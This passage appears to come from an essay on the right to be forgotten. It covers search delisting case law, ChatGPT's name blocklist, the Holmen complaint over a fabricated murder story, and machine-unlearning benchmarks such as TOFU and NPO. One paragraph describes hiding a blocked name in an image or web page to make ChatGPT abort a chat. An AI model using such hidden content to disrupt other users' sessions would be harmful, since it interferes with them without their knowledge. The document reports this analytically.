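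Indeterminacy about which flows are appropriate is also a weaker reason to prefer forgetting than it may seem. Someone who orders a model to forget Calder's diagnosis has judged that no flow of that information is appropriate. The order may be easier to check, but that judgment can be as contestable as any other.

Diamantis's objection applies more strongly to whoever operates the control. The company behind a chatbot decides what counts as a medical conversation or a journalist's inquiry, and it may have a commercial interest in answering. In Diamantis's courtroom someone argues for the individual, but Calder is not present when a stranger asks about her. The stranger can also keep returning with slightly different stories until one works, as Diamantis expects companies to do.

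His remedies include picking one party's view of the context, ranking the values, and banning a few practices in every context, such as facial recognition in public spaces. He doubts that the theory would be recognisable after these changes. The bans at least seem compatible with it, since an evaluator who considers every recipient and transmission principle may find that no flow is acceptable. The arithmetic above also supports a ban even where a few flows would be acceptable, if leaks are serious and people can easily talk their way past whoever judges the context.

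## Search delisting: cutting one route to a page that stays online

Once Ruth Calder's court file was online, her neighbour needed only her name to find it. European law has a remedy aimed at that kind of search. It is usually called the "right to be forgotten", although it only removes a link to the page, which stays online.

### Costeja's auction notice

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia twice printed a notice of a property auction connected with Mario Costeja González's social security debts. Twelve years later, a Google search for his name still led to both pages. Costeja complained to the Spanish data protection agency, saying the matter had been settled for years. He wanted the newspaper to remove or alter the pages and Google to stop showing them.

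The agency rejected the complaint against the newspaper because the Ministry of Labour had ordered the notice published to attract as many bidders as possible. It upheld the complaint against Google, which went to court. In May 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Google Spain SL and Google Inc v Gonzales* that a person can have a right against a search engine even if the publisher did nothing wrong and the page stays up.

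Google had argued that it indexes everything without singling out personal data, and that complaints belonged with the publisher. The Court of Justice replied that, unlike the newspaper, a name search collects scattered facts about one person into a "structured overview", from which any stranger can build a profile. Listing a page under someone's name may therefore intrude on their privacy more than publishing it did. The judges also reasoned that people who had to pursue publishers first would get little protection, because copies spread easily and EU law does not bind every publisher.

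Contextual integrity leads to a similar conclusion. Wide publicity served the notice's purpose until the auction was over. After that, it mostly served people curious about Costeja.

### Which parameters delisting changes

Delisting doesn't change the subject or the information type, since the notice is still about Costeja and his debts. La Vanguardia is still a sender, and anyone may still read the page. But Google stops acting as a sender when someone searches for Costeja's name. This changes the transmission principle, because the notice was previously available on demand through that search, and readers now have to reach it another way, such as through the newspaper's archive or a search for the auction.

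Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* gives the example of an article about John Smith's trip to Paris. If Google grants Smith's request to delist the article, it omits the article from results for "john smith" but still shows it in results for "trip to paris".

Delisting therefore depends on the query as well as the page's content, because Google can remove a page from the results for one query and keep it in the results for another. Google doesn't need to know who is searching or why. The query itself is evidence of purpose, since someone who types a name probably wants to know about the person, but it is very rough evidence. A bank checking a borrower and a former partner looking for something embarrassing would type the same name. However, a searcher can't get around the rule by claiming to be a lawyer, as they might if access depended on their reasons.

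Delisting makes a page harder to find, much as having to visit a courthouse makes court records harder to find. Srivastava reports in *Right to be forgotten* that the Delhi High Court directed search engines to remove certain judicial records from the results of name searches.

### The balancing test

Nobody has an automatic right to delisting. In *Google Spain*, the judges held that the person's rights generally override both the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the information through a name search. The main exception is for people with a role in public life, where the public's interest may be stronger. Costeja's notice was sixteen years old, and the judges saw no particular reason for the public to need to find it by searching his name, though they left the final decision to the Spanish court.

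A search engine may have to delist a link even when the information is accurate, because information that was true and lawful to process at first can become irrelevant or excessive over time. The person requesting delisting doesn't have to show that the link causes harm.

In *GC and Others v CNIL*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) considered four people whose requests Google had refused:

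- a former political aide, about a satirical photomontage that alleged an affair with the mayor she worked for
- a former spokesman for the Church of Scientology, about an article on a member's suicide
- a man questioned in an investigation of party funding that began in 1995, against whom the case was closed in 2010
- a man sentenced to seven years in prison for sexually assaulting children

The judges made the test more specific and left the French courts to decide who should win. EU law prohibits processing data about matters such as health, sex life, religion and political opinions, with some exceptions. If that prohibition had applied to search engines in full, Google might have had to vet every page before indexing it. The judges held that the prohibition applies only to the links Google displays, and only once somebody asks for a review. Google must then decide whether keeping the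 link in results for that person's name is "strictly necessary" for other people's freedom of information.

For out-of-date reports of criminal proceedings, the search engine has to consider how serious the offence was, how the case ended, how long ago it was, the person's public role and past conduct, the public's current interest, the form of the publication and its consequences for the person. Diamantis could fairly object that nobody has ranked these factors, but the test does have a default, which is that the person's rights normally prevail.

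Accuracy matters more in the party-funding case. Most of the articles dated from the start of the investigation, so they didn't mention that the man had been cleared. The Court of Justice held that even if such links may stay, Google must reorder the results so that they give a correct overall picture, with pages about the current legal position first. This remedy keeps every link in the results but makes a searcher likely to learn of the outcome before reading about the suspicion.

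### How far delisting reaches

CNIL, the French data protection authority, wanted Google to apply its delistings to every version of its search engine worldwide. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law did not require this, noting that many countries outside the EU do not recognise a right to delisting or approach it differently. The court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019), explains that Google must delist on the versions for all the member states and discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through versions for other countries.

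The ruling doesn't prohibit worldwide delisting. CNIL's *Right to be forgotten* concludes that the authority can still order it when a person's rights justify doing so.

Google removes delisted links from all its European sites and uses location signals to block them for searchers in the requester's country. If John Smith lives in Britain, a search for his name from Britain should not return the delisted page, even on google.com, but the same search from Brazil still can. The block therefore depends on the recipient's location as well as the query. This is compatible with Nissenbaum's view that privacy norms vary between cultures, but a searcher's apparent location is weak evidence of the norms that person lives under, and it is easy to disguise.

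### *Hurbain*: changing the article itself

The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that applies the European Convention on Human Rights, has gone further than delisting by approving the anonymisation of an article itself. In 1994 the Belgian newspaper Le Soir named the driver in a car accident that killed two people and injured three others. According to the court's *Judgment concerning Belgium* (2023), the driver served his sentence and obtained legal rehabilitation, but anyone could still find the article by entering his name in a search engine. At his request, the Belgian courts ordered Le Soir to anonymise the article in its electronic archive.

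Patrick Hurbain, the paper's publisher, argued that the order violated his freedom of expression. In July 2023 the court's Grand Chamber rejected his claim by 12 votes to 5 (Tomlinson, 2023, *Case Law, Strasbourg*).

The driver's problem was much like Costeja's, but the solution changed the article instead of the search results. The archived article still describes the accident and the deaths, but it no longer identifies the driver. Anonymisation is therefore a content-only rule. Every reader gets the same edited page, whatever they searched for, so a historian who wants the driver's name sees the same text as a curious neighbour.

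That is easier to defend if hardly anyone has a good reason to want the name. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of Hurbain v. Belgium*, the Belgian courts considered the seriousness of the events, found no topical, historical or scientific interest in the article, and noted that the driver was not well known.

Even an edit to a single newspaper article was hard to verify. In the European Court of Human Rights case *Hurbain v. Belgium*, the publisher said Le Soir had removed the driver's name from its public archive and a private "master archive". The Belgian government and the driver replied that people could still access the full article in late 2021.

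Opinions differ on whether the order was justified. Ni Chinneide (2023), in *Hurbain v Belgium*, thinks the outcome balanced the competing interests fairly. *European Court of Human Rights issues judgment in Hurbain v Belgium* (2023), by Media Defence, a press-freedom organisation that intervened in the case, describes the judgment as expanding the right to be forgotten. Removing one driver's name from an old report is a small loss, but editing an archive deserves more caution than delisting. A search engine can quickly restore a link, whereas a newspaper that edits its master archive as well as its website may no longer have a complete digital record to restore.

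### What Google grants

Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* counts 1,728,375 requests from late May 2014 to 16 February 2025, covering 6,809,234 web addresses. Google delisted 3,028,798 addresses, 51.3% of those it had finished reviewing. This is a share of pages, not people, since the average request lists about four addresses and Google can grant some while refusing others. Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026) reports that requests from Poland rose from about 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, with about half approved.

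About 91% of requests since 2016 have come from private individuals, like Costeja, and fewer than 2% from politicians and officials. But *Five years of the right to be forgotten* found that 1,000 requesters, many of them law firms and reputation managers, accounted for 16% of all the addresses.

Some decisions Google describes show how it applies the test. It delisted twelve pages about an Austrian student who had faced legal proceedings, later dropped, over nationalist lyrics on a fraternity's invitation. It kept all eleven pages that a Bulgarian politician had asked it to delist. Some of them mentioned the politician's sexual orientation, but the politician had already made that public in a book. It also kept four news articles about a person convicted of rape and sexual abuse.

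Google sorts requests automatically and sends the harder ones to human reviewers. Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process* reports a ruling that the company relied too much on standardised, automated responses. Judging context takes time, and a company that receives thousands of requests a week has an incentive to keep each review as short as possible.

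### Does delisting hide what people need to know?

The main objection to delisting is that it hides true information from people who may have good reason to want it. Google is making a version of this argument in Canada. *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes the case of a person who faced a criminal charge that was later dropped. The person said that articles about the charge had led to social stigma, lost job opportunities and a physical assault. Canada's privacy commissioner recommended that Google delist the articles from searches of the person's name. Google refused, and in August 2026 the commissioner applied for a court order. Google says that any right to delisting must be balanced against freedom of expression and access to information, and that the courts should define it.

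European judges reply that the information is still available because the page is still online, and that the link stays in place under the balancing test where the public's interest is strong enough.

The first reply is weaker than it sounds. A patient checking a surgeon's record may have only the surgeon's name to search for. That patient probably won't find a page that appears only for other queries. The courts' case therefore depends mostly on the second reply, which requires whoever applies the test to apply it well.

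The procedure makes this harder. Google hears from the person who wants the link removed. After delisting a page, it tries to notify the website's owner, who can ask for another review. But the patient cannot object, because they never learn that there was anything to find.

These are reasons to grant requests carefully, but they don't show that every true page should appear in searches for a person's name forever. In the Canadian case, a stranger who finds the old articles may well understand the person less well than one who finds nothing.

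### Unavailable or only hard to reach

The philosopher Floridi (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, places delisting in a "delete culture". For most of history, people had to work to record and keep information, but digital records accumulate by default, so the important decision is now what to remove. Floridi, who discloses that he sat on Google's advisory board, distinguishes deleting information, which makes it *unavailable*, from blocking it, which makes it *inaccessible*.

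His example of deletion is the British regulator's order that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica delete the data it held. His example of blocking is *Google Spain*, where the information stayed available but became inaccessible in some circumstances. He complains that research on machine unlearning often misdescribes the right to be forgotten as a right to deletion. Blocking is cheaper, more flexible and easier to reverse than deletion, but it is also easier to evade, for instance with a VPN, which disguises the user's location.

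For chatbots, though, Floridi would prefer removing information to blocking it. A developer could block answers about Costeja's debts, but users might get around the block. Floridi argues that a chatbot has learnt from its data but "does not hold the data", so there is no file to erase, unlike at Cambridge Analytica. The model would have to unlearn the information instead, and he suggests that people may one day claim a "right to be unlearnt".

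He also sees risks if unlearning succeeds. Governments could use it for censorship, and developers might train on data carelessly because they could remove it later. Or developers might rarely use unlearning, because blocking costs less.

Floridi's distinction is useful, but his proposed right to be unlearnt would give Costeja more than the Court of Justice did. The judges left the notice available to someone researching the auction, and a model that had unlearnt Costeja's part in it couldn't tell that person about it. The fact that people can get around a block isn't decisive, because they can get around delisting too, and the judges in *Google v CNIL* accepted measures that seriously discourage them from doing so. A right to be unlearnt is closer to the remedy in *Hurbain*, which removed the name for every reader, and it would need a similar finding that almost nobody has a good reason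 to ask for the information.

### Why the remedy works for an index

Delisting can be so selective because of how a search engine presents information. Let $I$ be the set of pairs $(q, p)$ in which query $q$ returns page $p$. Let $N$ be the queries that contain Costeja's name, and $P$ the two pages from La Vanguardia. After delisting, the pairs that remain are

$$I' = I \setminus (N \times P).$$

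Costeja's name still returns other pages, and the two newspaper pages still appear for other queries. A search engine computes many results when a query arrives and doesn't store every pair of query and page, but a rule can still remove individual links from the results. Google can check the rule by searching for the name and reverse it by showing the links again.

Delisting works because the entries are discrete, so Google can remove one without disturbing the others. It also works because Google can tell from the query, before answering, whether someone is looking for Costeja by name.

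A language model's parameters contain no such entries. What the model learnt from the auction notice is spread across parameters that it also uses to write Spanish and to answer questions about other people. A developer therefore can't delete a single pair to break the connection from Costeja's name to his debts while keeping the connection from the auction to Costeja. A filter could look for his name in the prompt, but a user can start by asking about the auction and then ask about the property's owner without ever typing his name.

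The Canadian commissioner has asked the court to order Google to delist the articles and, if necessary, remove related text from AI Mode, the part of Google's search that writes its own answers. The commissioner can identify the articles by their web addresses, but AI Mode can word the same information differently each time someone asks.

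## Names that ChatGPT would not say

A chatbot can word the same information differently each time. OpenAI had already tried a blunter solution to this problem by making ChatGPT stop responding whenever certain people's names came up.

Users noticed that ChatGPT would not say the name "David Mayer" in late November 2024, when someone on Reddit asked about it. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that if a prompt contained the name anywhere, ChatGPT said it was "unable to produce a response", showed an error message and ended the chat. An article in the AI Incident Database says that when users asked who David Mayer was, ChatGPT began an answer, then deleted it. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left had the same effect. That prompt doesn't contain the name in its normal spelling, so OpenAI was probably checking ChatGPT's replies as well as users' prompts.

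Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) found that the names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which lets other companies build software on its models. The models could still write the names, so the block was a filter on the ChatGPT product.

### Who was on the list

Users found six blocked names, and only one has a well-documented history. In early 2023, ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery that he had in fact exposed as a whistleblower. Hood threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. In April, OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. A few months later, an Ars Technica reporter found that ChatGPT would not write Hood's name at all.

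ChatGPT also accused Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, of sexual harassment on a trip that never took place, citing a Washington Post article that does not exist. Turley wrote about this publicly, but told 404 Media that he had not sued OpenAI and had never heard from the company.

Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had posted about how to make OpenAI delete his data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* infers that OpenAI responded by blocking his name. Nobody has found out why the name of David Faber, a CNBC news anchor, was blocked. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who has lectured on the right to be forgotten, said he had not asked for his name to be blocked.

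The block on the name "David Mayer" was apparently a mistake. OpenAI said one of its tools had wrongly flagged the name, and lifted the block within days. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) describes one David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used the same name as an alias, which disrupted the professor's travel, bank transactions and correspondence for years. OpenAI would not say whether these problems were related to the block.

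OpenAI's only comment on the other names was that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy". Complaints probably led to the blocks, though not every complaint resulted in one. Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, and ChatGPT still wrote his name when Ars Technica tested it.

### Matching a name instead of a claim

OpenAI's filter was cruder than the content-only rules described earlier because it checked only whether a string of letters appeared. Many people can share a name, so the string did not reliably identify the person the information was about. The filter also ignored the type of information.

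In an example from Ars Technica, the filter stops ChatGPT from helping a teacher sort a class list that includes a student named David Mayer. The filter also stopped ChatGPT from discussing Faber's journalism or Zittrain's work on AI regulation. It kept ChatGPT from saying that Hood was the whistleblower, as well as from repeating the lie about him. Turley complained to The New York Times that it was chilling for academics to be falsely accused and then "effectively erased". He also couldn't ask ChatGPT about himself to find out whether it would still make the accusation.

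The filter also blocked too little. An answer about "the Australian mayor in the bribery case" could repeat the false story without using Hood's name. Software built on the API had no such block.

Blocking names also let strangers interrupt other people's chats. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of a maths problem. When a user gave ChatGPT the picture, the chat stopped for no visible reason. Ars Technica suggests that a website owner could keep ChatGPT from processing a page by adding a blocked name to it.

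A content-only rule would work quite well for Hood's complaint. Calder's neurologist needs her diagnosis, but nobody needs ChatGPT to tell them, as fact, that Hood went to prison for bribery. A reporter writing about the error might want to quote it, but that is a small exception. OpenAI's mistake was therefore to block Hood's name instead of the false claim about him, not to treat everyone who asked about him alike.

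Blocking the claim is much harder than blocking the name, because a filter would have to recognise the claim in any wording and distinguish "Hood took bribes" from "ChatGPT falsely said that Hood took bribes". This probably explains why a company facing a 28-day deadline would block the name instead.

### A list of things to hide

OpenAI has to keep a name on file to block it, even when the person has asked the company to delete their information. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI told Canadian regulators that it could not feasibly "untrain" its models to remove particular personal information. Instead, it adds the person's verified details to a blocklist and filters them out of future training data.

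A list of names reveals fairly little. Advertisers keep similar lists of people who have opted out, to avoid contacting them again. But a more precise filter needs a more revealing list. OpenAI has since developed a way to block particular details about a public figure while letting ChatGPT discuss the rest of that person's life. If it did the same for Ruth Calder, so that ChatGPT could discuss her lawsuit but not her epilepsy, it would need some record connecting her to epilepsy. A hacker who stole these records would have the facts that people wanted hidden.

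OpenAI could reduce this risk by storing scrambled versions of the entries. That works best for exact strings such as phone numbers. ChatGPT can describe epilepsy in many ways, so a filter has to recognise the meaning, which scrambling destroys. Someone who stole the list and the scrambling method could also scramble every name in a phone book and look for matches.

People can also discover what is on the list by using the product. In 2024, users found six entries by trying names, and the error messages made them wonder what OpenAI was hiding. Some Reddit users concluded that the blocked David Mayer was David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, although no evidence supported this. An answer that quietly omits a detail attracts less attention than one that ends the chat. But if ChatGPT discusses everything about Calder except her health, a suspicious employer may still guess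 why.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen and the murders that never happened

noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, has challenged OpenAI's approach in two complaints. The first, in 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and, by noyb's account, couldn't block it without blocking everything about the person. Analytics Insight's *ChatGPT Under Fire* reports that Austria passed that complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

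The second complaint is about a more serious error. According to noyb (2025), a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to kill a third. It said that the two boys had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that Holmen had been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

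In reality, nobody had accused Holmen of a crime, and no court has sentenced him. But he is from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to the real one.

It is unclear where the correct details came from. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so a model could guess it from a Norwegian name, but it would be less likely to guess three sons with roughly the right age gap. The Decoder could not reproduce the answer in ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and noted that Holmen's earlier prompts might have influenced the original answer. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of past chats was off and that other accounts gave the same answer, but it has not published evidence of this. OpenAI did not deny that ChatGPT had written the story, but told the BBC that the case involved an earlier version of ChatGPT (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said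 he killed his children*).

### Why deleting training data may not help Holmen

The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data. noyb wants the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune its model to give accurate results about Holmen, and it also suggests a fine.

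Deleting training data would be an odd remedy, because presumably no document said that Holmen had killed anyone. If OpenAI exactly unlearned every passage that mentions him, ChatGPT would be as likely to call him a murderer as a model retrained without those passages. Holmen needs that likelihood to be close to zero, but the retrained model might also invent a crime. Its training data would still include many news stories about Norwegians and murder trials, and the question "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" suggests that he is someone people have heard of.

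Unlearning true passages about Holmen might even make the murder story more likely. Chatbots tend to invent facts about people they have little information on, and those passages would give the model something correct to say. Their memorisation score for the murder story, which measures how much a training example raises the probability of an answer, could therefore be negative.

If ChatGPT learnt the correct details about Holmen's sons from a web page, unlearning that page might remove those details. Removing them would make the false story less convincing, and Holmen might want this for his family's privacy, but it would not stop ChatGPT from calling him a murderer.

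A developer can better fix a falsehood by training a model to admit that it has no information about someone, or by having it look the person up. Canadian regulators report that OpenAI now handles some correction requests by prompting ChatGPT to search the web when someone asks about the person. noyb accepts in its complaint that web search may make the murder story about Holmen less likely to reappear. But a search for him will also find news reports about his complaint, which repeat the accusation to deny it.

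OpenAI has made its models more accurate in general. According to the full report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, an earlier OpenAI test of questions about people found accuracy between 15.5% and 70%, depending on the model. When OpenAI later asked GPT-5-Thinking for short biographies, the hallucination rate was 3.7% without web search and 1.0% with it. But those biographies were of notable people, about whom plenty of information is available. Holmen is not a public figure, and an average is weak evidence of how often a model falsely accuses people like him of crimes.

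### Does a model contain personal data?

Scorza requested deletion, which Article 17 of the GDPR covers. A person can demand erasure if, for example, a company no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information. Article 17 is easy to apply to a customer database, but for a language model, regulators first have to decide whether it contains any personal data to erase.

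Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores fragments of words and the statistical relations between them, not information about identifiable people. It concluded that people have no right to erasure or correction in the model itself, but do have rights over the inputs and outputs of a system such as ChatGPT. On this view, an effective output filter could give Scorza everything the law entitles him to with respect to the model.

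The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different position that December. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though the model contains no searchable records. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone, using any means reasonably likely to be used, could extract personal data about people in its training data or obtain it by querying the model. Authorities must judge this case by case.

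The opinion also recognises that people may obtain *inaccurate* personal data from a model, because the model infers it statistically. This seems to describe Holmen's case, and it weakens the argument that an invented murder isn't personal data because it was never in the training set.

The EDPB says that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order the developer to erase part of the training data or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate. The EDPB mentions output filters favourably, but mainly as extra safeguards that can help a developer justify using personal data. It warns against confusing such safeguards with what the law already requires. A filter may therefore help OpenAI show that it has a lawful basis for running ChatGPT, but that wouldn't settle whether OpenAI has complied with Scorza's request.

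CNIL, the French authority, addressed that question more directly in guidance published in February 2025. It prefers retraining where this is feasible and proportionate, but accepts that robust output filters may be enough otherwise. It also recommends using general rules to limit the generation of personal data, rather than a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights.

CNIL's preference makes sense after the David Mayer episode. A general rule against giving out private phone numbers needs no list of names, and it protects people who never complained. OpenAI has agreed with the Canadian regulators to test such a rule, under which its models would refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' minor relatives, even when those details are online. A general rule would be harder to write for Hood's case. "Do not falsely accuse people of bribery" is a good rule, but a filter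 can apply it only with information about which accusations are false.

Hamburg's position is easier for developers to comply with, but it relies on the fact that models store information as statistical relations. That makes no difference to Calder if a stranger can reliably get her diagnosis by asking a model about her. The EDPB's test is better because it depends on what people can get out of the model. Under that test, a developer who releases a model's weights can't rely on a filter that anyone who downloads them can remove.

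### How OpenAI decides what to remove

Anyone, with or without an account, can now ask OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving out information about them. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks for the details that appear, links to the chats, reasons for the removal and proof of identity. To qualify, the information must be inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate, which is close to the standard the European judges set for Google.

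OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers the person's role in public life, the age and sensitivity of the information, the harm it causes and whether it came from an official source. It gives more protection to information about children. Information that helps users judge someone's professional conduct is more likely to stay, which would matter to a patient asking about a surgeon. No single factor decides the outcome, and OpenAI does not say which side prevails if they are evenly balanced, whereas under *Google Spain* the person's rights generally prevail.

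OpenAI wants reliable evidence that information is inaccurate, and says it can't investigate disputed facts itself. A court decision can help show that a claim is wrong, but Holmen has no acquittal to send because he was never tried. He would have to prove that events ChatGPT described without any evidence never happened.

Under this procedure, OpenAI considers context when it decides on the request, but not when someone later asks the question. If OpenAI blocks ChatGPT from disclosing Calder's epilepsy to keep it from strangers, ChatGPT will withhold it from her neurologist too. Delisting a page leaves other ways to reach it, but a user can find a blocked detail only by looking outside ChatGPT.

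People with common names face another difficulty. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it acts on a request only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person asking, and the regulators found that this often may not be possible. In 2024, blocking a common name affected people who had nothing to do with the complaint. Stricter identity checks avoid this, but they leave some people who have genuine complaints without a remedy.

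### Where the cases stood in late 2026

Holmen was still waiting for a decision in November 2026, twenty months after noyb filed his complaint. noyb had tried to keep the case in Norway by directing it at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish office mostly handled sales and had no real control over the model. But Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by June 2025, according to noyb's case log.

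OpenAI also escaped its largest European penalty on jurisdictional grounds. Italy's data protection authority had fined the company €15 million in November 2024 over matters including its legal basis for training and its failure to report a data breach. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because responsibility had passed to Ireland nine months before the Italian decision. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

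Canadian regulators did rule on the substance, finding in May 2026 that OpenAI had failed to give people adequate ways to access, correct and delete their information in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both of which it had retired by then. They called the blocklist a pragmatic solution for correction requests, but said it left gaps, especially for people whose identity OpenAI could not verify. The federal commissioner considered the case conditionally resolved after OpenAI promised further changes, but the regulators in Alberta and British Columbia did not, because they found that OpenAI had no valid consent for the data it had scraped from the web and could not obtain that consent.

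In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes would make it easier for developers to justify training on personal data. A developer that found sensitive data, such as health information, in its training data or model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching other people. The law would then explicitly allow Calder's diagnosis to be suppressed rather than removed, depending on how much effort removal took.

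## Benchmarks that ask a model to forget a person

A developer that says it has removed Calder's diagnosis from a model needs a way to show it. Researchers test unlearning methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of training text, questions and scoring rules. A benchmark's builders must decide what the model should forget, what it should keep and what counts as success, so each benchmark contains a specific definition of forgetting a person.

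### TOFU and its invented authors

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) consider a private individual who appears in one Wikipedia article and wants a chatbot to stop answering questions about them. This is hard to test with a real person because the model's training data may include other text about them. The researchers instead had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. An early, loosely worded prompt produced many authors born around 1975 whose book titles mentioned tides and shadows, so the researchers specified details such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions in advance.

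The experiment then runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on all 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, so that it knows the authors. Llama-2-7B's answers went from a 0.36 overlap with the correct ones to 0.98.
2. Pick 2, 10 or 20 authors as the forget set. The others are the retain set.
3. Apply an unlearning method to the fine-tuned model.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the retain set alone. This is the retrained reference.
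5. Ask both models about the forgotten authors and compare them.

The comparison uses a number called the truth ratio. For a question $q$, let $\tilde a$ be a paraphrase of the correct answer and $A$ a set of five wrong answers in the same form. Then

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where the exponents correct for the length of each answer. One question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong ones is romance. If the length-corrected probabilities are 0.8 for the correct answer and 0.2 on average for the wrong ones, $R$ is 0.25. A model that can't tell them apart scores about 1. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording the model saw.

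No particular value of $R$ is right. What matters is whether the unlearned model's ratios, taken over all the questions about the forgotten authors, look like the retrained model's. Maini and colleagues check this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

$$D = \sup_x |F_U(x) - F_R(x)|,$$

and turns it into a p-value, which they call forget quality. A high value means that the test found no clear difference. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

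Failing to find a difference between two models is weak evidence that they match when there are few questions. By the formula in the TOFU paper's appendix, two models tested on 20 authors (400 questions) fail once the gap between them exceeds about 0.10. The limit rises to 0.30 with two authors and to about 0.43 with one author, the case that matters for Calder. Even so, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached the 0.05 needed to pass when there were two authors to forget.

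When there were more authors to forget, some methods did pass, but only by badly damaging the model. One unlearned model answered a question about an author's future plans with a phrase that ended in "running running running". A model that produces gibberish can still score well on forget quality, because it gives right and wrong answers equally low probabilities. The benchmark therefore also includes questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. When the researchers unlearned ten authors with one method, performance fell fastest on the other invented authors, more slowly on real ones, and hardly at all on general facts.

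TOFU is still in use, for example in *TULIP* (2026). Its merit is that the target is definite, but only because Maini and colleagues give the developer the complete forget set. They say that finding this set is a separate problem, which they leave out. They also leave out forgetting a single fact about a person. In the terms of contextual integrity, TOFU specifies only the subject, so the model must forget everything about Carmen Montenegro, whoever is asking.

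### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Most of the methods that researchers run on these benchmarks start from the ordinary training loss. For a question $q$ with answer $a$, that loss is

$$\ell(q,a) = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i} \log P_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}),$$

where $a_i$ is the $i$-th token (a word or piece of a word) and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Training lowers the loss, which makes the answer more probable. *Gradient ascent* runs this backwards and raises the loss on the forget set $F$, which is the same as minimising

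$$L_{\text{GA}} = -\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{(q,a)\in F} \ell(q,a).$$

As an answer's probability approaches zero, its logarithm approaches minus infinity, so training to lower that logarithm can always improve the objective further, even long after the model has stopped giving the answer. The weights that store the answer are also used for other tasks, so continued training severely damages the model's general abilities. A common remedy is to add the ordinary loss on the retain set, so that the model also trains on what it should keep.

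*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) adapts training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but keeps only the rejected ones. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) writes its loss in a form equivalent to

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \rho^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{P_\theta(a \mid q)}{P_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)}.$$

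Here $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, so $\rho$ starts at 1 and falls as the answer becomes less likely. The loss can't drop below zero, which, as *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) explains, makes collapse less likely. Differentiating shows why:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\in F}\left[\frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1+\rho^{\beta}}\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a \mid q)\right].$$

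The fraction is the strength of the push, which starts at 1 and shrinks as $\rho$ does. Once an answer is a thousand times less likely than before, the strength has fallen to 0.004 if $\beta = 0.9$, but only to 0.67 if $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

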